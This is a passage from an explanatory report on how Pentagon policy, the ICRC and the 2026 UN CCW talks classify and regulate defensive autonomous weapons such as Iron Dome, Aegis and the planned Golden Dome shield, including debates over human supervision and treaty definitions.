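If the batteries can launch only when a person has approved the target, they are semi-autonomous and need no senior review. If they also have an automatic mode that the Army intends to use, they count as autonomous weapons under the 2023 text and need the local-defence exemption to avoid that review. An American air base under rocket attack fits the exemption well because it is an installation with personnel, the attack is time-critical and the targets are materiel. Dispersed launchers may have been a problem under the 2012 text, which was in force when the Army bought the batteries, but they are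 not a problem under the 2023 text.

The Pentagon's exemption doesn't clearly cover the defense of cities, the job that made Iron Dome the standard example of acceptable autonomy. The exemption refers to installations, which in American military usage are bases or similar sites, and only a generous reading would include Tel Aviv or Los Angeles. An Army battery protecting a city in automatic mode would therefore probably need senior review, though the reviewers might well approve it.

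### Is "defensive" a kind of weapon?

The exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. The 2023 text also requires commanders to get specific approval before using or modifying weapons in ways that fall outside the exempt uses. The same weapon can therefore count as "defensive" in one use but not in another.

Just Security makes a similar point about autonomy itself, using the Altius, an attack drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission with a person only supervising. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack, so the drone was operating as a semi-autonomous weapon although it was capable of more autonomy.

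Design still limits what users can do. The Tamir is built to hit things in the air, and Iron Dome's software selects rockets by where they will land, so converting a battery to attack a town would take a lot of work. Aegis is more adaptable because its ship can sail to another country's coast and defend itself there, as the Vincennes was doing in the Strait of Hormuz. Even Iron Dome has offensive value, since a country losing few people to rockets can continue its own bombing campaign for longer.

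The 2023 exemption for uncrewed vehicles stretches the idea of defence furthest. A navy can send an uncrewed vessel into waters where it wouldn't risk a crew. A supervised weapon on board could then target whatever threatens the vessel, and the exemption doesn't require the attack to be urgent or the defence to be local. This is defensive in a way, but it has little in common with guarding a base.

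### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and to review the policy every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and the 2023 wording still appeared to be the latest public version in early December.

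The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also for systems that are reliable and controllable. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth has meanwhile moved to speed up counter-drone defences. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) reports that Hegseth told officials in a memo of 28 September to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as operational risks. The memo covers radio frequencies, safety reviews and software approvals, and is not the awaited revision.

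In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the Pentagon's senior review process into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Autonomous weapons would have to allow supervision, give operators a way to intervene or stop them, and keep records of how they select targets. The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, which could show how often systems like Iron Dome launch by mistake.

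### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, originally called "Iron Dome for America", is the missile shield for the United States that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Its targets include intercontinental missiles, and the plans include interceptors in orbit that would strike a missile soon after launch, while its motor is still burning. Some supporters claim that people are too slow to manage such intercepts and that the shield's battle management must be fully autonomous.

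The time is short. Suppose a missile's motors burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to detect it and work out its course, and an interceptor needs 110 seconds to reach it. That leaves 25 seconds for a decision, more than the 14 seconds Kisilov had near Eilat, though one officer facing four rockets has an easier job than a command facing a hundred missiles.

Even if 25 seconds is too short for people to approve each launch, the system need not be fully autonomous. A supervised system already fires without waiting for approval, so removing the supervisor's power to stop it saves no time. Lost communications are a better argument for full autonomy, because an enemy might jam the link to an interceptor in orbit. But officers could deal with that by activating the interceptors only in a crisis and for a limited period, after which they would hold fire.

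There are also strong reasons to keep a person supervising the system. A rocket carrying astronauts can look much like one carrying a warhead in its first minutes of flight. *Army of None* opens with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose satellite warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983. Petrov doubted that a real attack would be so small, checked with ground radars, which showed nothing, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight on clouds had caused the false alarm. Firing an interceptor at a reflection would do far less harm than a nuclear reply, but shooting down another power's spacecraft during a crisis could start the war that the shield is meant to protect against.

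A 1987 law requires a human decision for defences that fire at ballistic missiles in their boost phase. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, calls for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal engagements generally. It is less clear how that minimum would apply to shooting down a missile, since nobody is aboard.

CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. Golden Dome shows why that might matter, because an orbital interceptor that only obeyed orders could look semi-autonomous even if software had issued them. A fully autonomous Golden Dome would still fall outside the 2023 directive's local-defence exemption, since it would have no operator supervising it and would cover a continent rather than a local area. It would need senior review or a waiver from the deputy defence secretary.

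## Defensive systems in Red Cross positions and the UN weapons talks

The Pentagon counts supervised defences like Phalanx as autonomous weapons but exempts them from senior review. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that promotes the laws of war, also counts them as autonomous, but wants a treaty to limit how armies use them. According to the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the aim is to stop the most unacceptable autonomous weapons rather than ban them all. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 members decide by consensus.

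### What the ICRC counts as autonomous

The ICRC held expert meetings in 2014 and 2016 that focused on a weapon's "critical functions", meaning selecting a target and attacking it. The ICRC considers a weapon autonomous if it does both without human intervention, however simple the weapon is and whatever its purpose. In 2021 the ICRC called for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict and those that target people, and would limit the rest.

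The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, a position paper from late 2025, makes the fullest legal case for these rules. After a person activates an autonomous weapon, its sensors trigger a strike when something matches a "target profile", such as a certain shape, speed or radar signature. Landmines work this way, and so do close-in weapon systems and the active protection systems that defend tanks, in at least some modes. The paper names both of these defensive systems but not Iron Dome, which would belong with them if it can launch by itself. If an officer has to approve every launch, its software is closer to a decision aid, which the ICRC leaves out of its definition of autonomous weapons.

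The ICRC bases its proposed limits partly on current military practice. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, military radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time.

The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives *by nature*, which are objects that are military in themselves, such as missiles, radars and warships. Under international humanitarian law (IHL), other objects can become military objectives through their location, purpose or use, like a hotel where troops are staying. These are much harder for an autonomous weapon because the person who activates it has to judge in advance whatever it might strike later, and their status can change in the meantime, while a missile's does not. A truck that carries soldiers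 in the morning may carry fleeing families in the afternoon, and it looks the same to a sensor.

### Iron Dome under the proposed limits

Shooting down a rocket is legally an attack, because Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, counts even defensive violence against an enemy as an attack. Israel hasn't joined that treaty, but the ICRC regards the main rules on attacks as customary law, which binds every state. Those rules therefore apply even to a battery described as defensive.

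States disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins when a person activates the weapon. On that view, an officer who switched Iron Dome to automatic fire would have to consider, at that moment, everything the battery might hit until somebody switched it back.

Iron Dome fits the limit on types of target well, because a rocket in flight is one of the clearest examples of a military objective by nature. Drones are less clear. A purpose-built attack drone qualifies, but a shop-bought quadcopter carrying a grenade is arguably military only by use. The limit also concerns what the weapon is meant to hit, so it does not address errors like the one in 2018, when gunfire matched the profile of a rocket.

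The ICRC wants limits on how long an autonomous weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many engagements it carries out. An Iron Dome battery stays in place for weeks and covers a whole town, but it need not fire automatically for the whole deployment. If an airliner crosses the battery's reach every 20 minutes, 72 pass through during a full day of automatic fire, compared with an average of half an airliner during a ten-minute barrage. The number of engagements is also limited because the battery's launchers hold at most 80 interceptors before somebody reloads them.

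The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Read literally, this limit would forbid automatic fire over the city of Ashkelon, which is what Iron Dome is for. Iron Dome is the best-known example of acceptable autonomy, yet it fits poorly with the ICRC's account of normal practice.

A looser reading would consider where the strike takes effect. The ICRC wants the limit to keep civilians out of the area that strikes affect and to prevent changing circumstances from undermining a commander's judgement about proportionality, which weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. An interception happens high in the air, so people in aircraft are most exposed to it, but debris still falls on anyone below.

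Interception is also unusual because holding fire endangers civilians too. Suppose, for illustration, that an unintercepted rocket has a 1 in 20 chance of killing someone, and that debris from an interception has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Firing then makes the town safer whenever the threat is more than 2% likely to be real. It would be strange for a rule meant to protect civilians to forbid firing in those cases.

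Israel could come closer to meeting the limit by closing the airspace to airliners during automatic fire, which would work like a barrier on the ground. Sirens and shelters help protect people from debris. These measures would not have protected the F-15 in 2021, because the limit concerns civilians, not an army's own pilots. A treaty could allow automatic interception of munitions over inhabited places, which seems more honest than treating a town as if it were empty. The ICRC's paper contains no such exception.

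The ICRC asks that users be able to supervise effectively and intervene in time "to the maximum extent feasible". That qualification matters in a barrage, when a crew has almost no time for each rocket. Bode and Watts would probably call supervision at that speed control in name only. The ICRC adds that armies may have to choose a method that allows human intervention if one is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. For Iron Dome, this suggests that automatic fire is easier to justify in a barrage than when few rockets are coming in. Kisilov's crew dealt with four rockets in 14 seconds, so an army would need a good reason to take the decision away from a crew facing a similar attack.

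**Deactivation.** Where supervision isn't feasible, the ICRC wants weapons to destroy or neutralise themselves. The Tamir interceptor self-destructs if it finds no target, and a crew can destroy it in flight. This is probably the limit that Iron Dome meets most easily.

The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons probably would not cover Iron Dome, because a rocket's path follows well-understood physics. But the ICRC expects users to understand the sensors, the target profile and the risk of error in the conditions they face. It also says that a state must repeat its legal review when a modification changes how a weapon functions. It is unclear whether a new sensitivity setting counts as a modification. In 2018 a new setting appears to have changed what the system classified as a rocket, which is a reason to treat such changes as modifications.

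### How states have argued about air defences

The CCW talks began with informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. States set up a formal expert group in 2016 and endorsed guiding principles in 2019, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the group to draft elements of an "instrument" but did not decide whether it would be binding.

Some governments have argued that autonomy can protect people. In a 2018 working paper, the United States wrote that automated targeting could make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians. Air defences are the easiest examples for this argument because they destroy incoming weapons that could otherwise hit people. That same year, China proposed a very narrow definition of autonomous weapons, covering only those that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. This definition excludes Iron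 Dome and nearly every other weapon that an army would want.

In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch described Iron Dome and Phalanx as "automatic weapons defense systems", which it saw as a step towards killer robots but not yet examples of them. That distinction is a sensible guide to which weapons to worry about first, but it works poorly as a legal boundary because the same battery can protect a town or an advancing army.

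Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE on LAWS from 2024 to 2026, acknowledged in a briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, that whether to include existing defensive systems was controversial. A draft from July 2024 expressly excluded mines and remote-controlled munitions, among other things. The British campaign group Article 36 objected in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) that mines do fit the description of an autonomous weapon, and warned against loopholes. By December 2025, the group's *Rolling text* (2025) had replaced the list of exclusions with a clause allowing for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later.

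### The definition adopted in September 2026

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Its draft defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator.

On the first day, the American delegate asked to add that the weapon engages its target "with lethal force", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The Russian delegate wanted "causing death to a person", arguing that the group had no mandate to deal with weapons that only damage infrastructure. The Russian wording would exclude Iron Dome, since its targets are unmanned. The American wording is harder to apply, since a Tamir aimed at a rocket still carries a warhead that could kill a pilot. Israel welcomed the American addition, according to the United Nations transcript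 of 1 September, while Belgium feared it would exclude some weapons.

The draft also excluded a weapon when the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or group of targets. The chair suggested requiring them to determine the moment of engagement as well. Israel's delegate objected that what matters is who determines the target. China's delegate pointed out that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that their operators can't know the moment of engagement in advance. With the added condition, the draft would therefore cover many weapons that are not autonomous. Both objections apply to air defences in which a person approves a target and a computer works out when to fire.

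Pakistan worried that a "group of targets" could mean anything with certain characteristics, in which case the exclusion would cover a munition sent over a wide area to hunt for a whole category of objects. That description fits Harpy fairly well. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch answered on 4 September that a specific group means one the personnel have themselves identified, such as a particular formation, and not a class of targets from which the system makes its own selection.

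By that test, the four rockets Kisilov saw on his screen near Eilat were a specific group, and his decision to intercept them was a human choice of targets. A standing order to shoot down anything heading for Ashkelon describes a class, and a battery acting on it would be an autonomous weapon. One approval for a salvo of 50 is in between. It probably counts as human selection if the officer is looking at those rockets, but not if it also covers rockets not yet launched.

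The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. A defensive purpose therefore does not exempt a system from the definition. If capability is the test, whether Iron Dome has an automatic mode matters more than the conflicting accounts of who presses the button. This test is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for targets that people choose, and a battery with both modes could arguably move in and out of the definition depending on which mode it was using.

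Falling under the definition would not make Iron Dome illegal. Pakistan's delegate stressed that the definition prohibits nothing by itself, and Brazil, speaking for 39 members of the convention, backed a two-tier scheme that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others. Sri Lanka, which wants a binding treaty, supported a neutral definition that applies whatever a weapon targets, followed by an unconditional ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Iron Dome would be in the regulated tier. A broad definition is less threatening to governments that favour the two-tier scheme than to those that expect every weapon it covers to be banned eventually.

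### The missing limit and the November decision

Under the December 2025 draft, states were to keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects" to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians. Iron Dome could meet these terms fairly easily, because the draft did not require civilians to be absent. "Military objects" is also vaguer than the ICRC's "military objectives by nature", and a government might read it to include a truck carrying soldiers.

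The draft report that in den Bosch circulated on 7 July 2026 had no such restriction. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but said that removing the restriction significantly undermined it. It asked the group to restore the restriction, adding the words "by nature", and to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In den Bosch went through the main changes in his revised draft on 3 September, and according to the United Nations transcript, neither proposal was among them. He had also removed a paragraph against manufacturing or transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL, because some delegations thought its wording sounded like a treaty. Switzerland called what remained the minimum for moving forward.

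The missing restriction does not change what Iron Dome may shoot at, but it matters more for other weapons. Without the restriction, an autonomous weapon that searches for trucks is subject to the same basic rules as one that intercepts rockets. General rules on distinguishing civilians from military targets would still apply, but each commander would decide whether a machine could comply with them.

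The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of in den Bosch's later remarks to diplomats preparing for the convention's Review Conference. Türkiye had already stated for the record that the text created no new obligations and did not rule out autonomous self-protection functions that a person had authorised beforehand.

On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for moving to negotiations. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that only five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. A week earlier, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years to produce a draft protocol that would bind the states that joined it. The United States and Russia preferred voluntary guidelines.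 Midway through the CCW Review Conference in November, a count by Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, showed that a large majority of CCW members favoured binding rules, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single objection can block them.

On 21 November the conference agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) calls the result minimal because diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The experts must also decide whether to use the clause on excluding certain types of systems, so any government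 that wants air defences left out will have another chance to argue for that.
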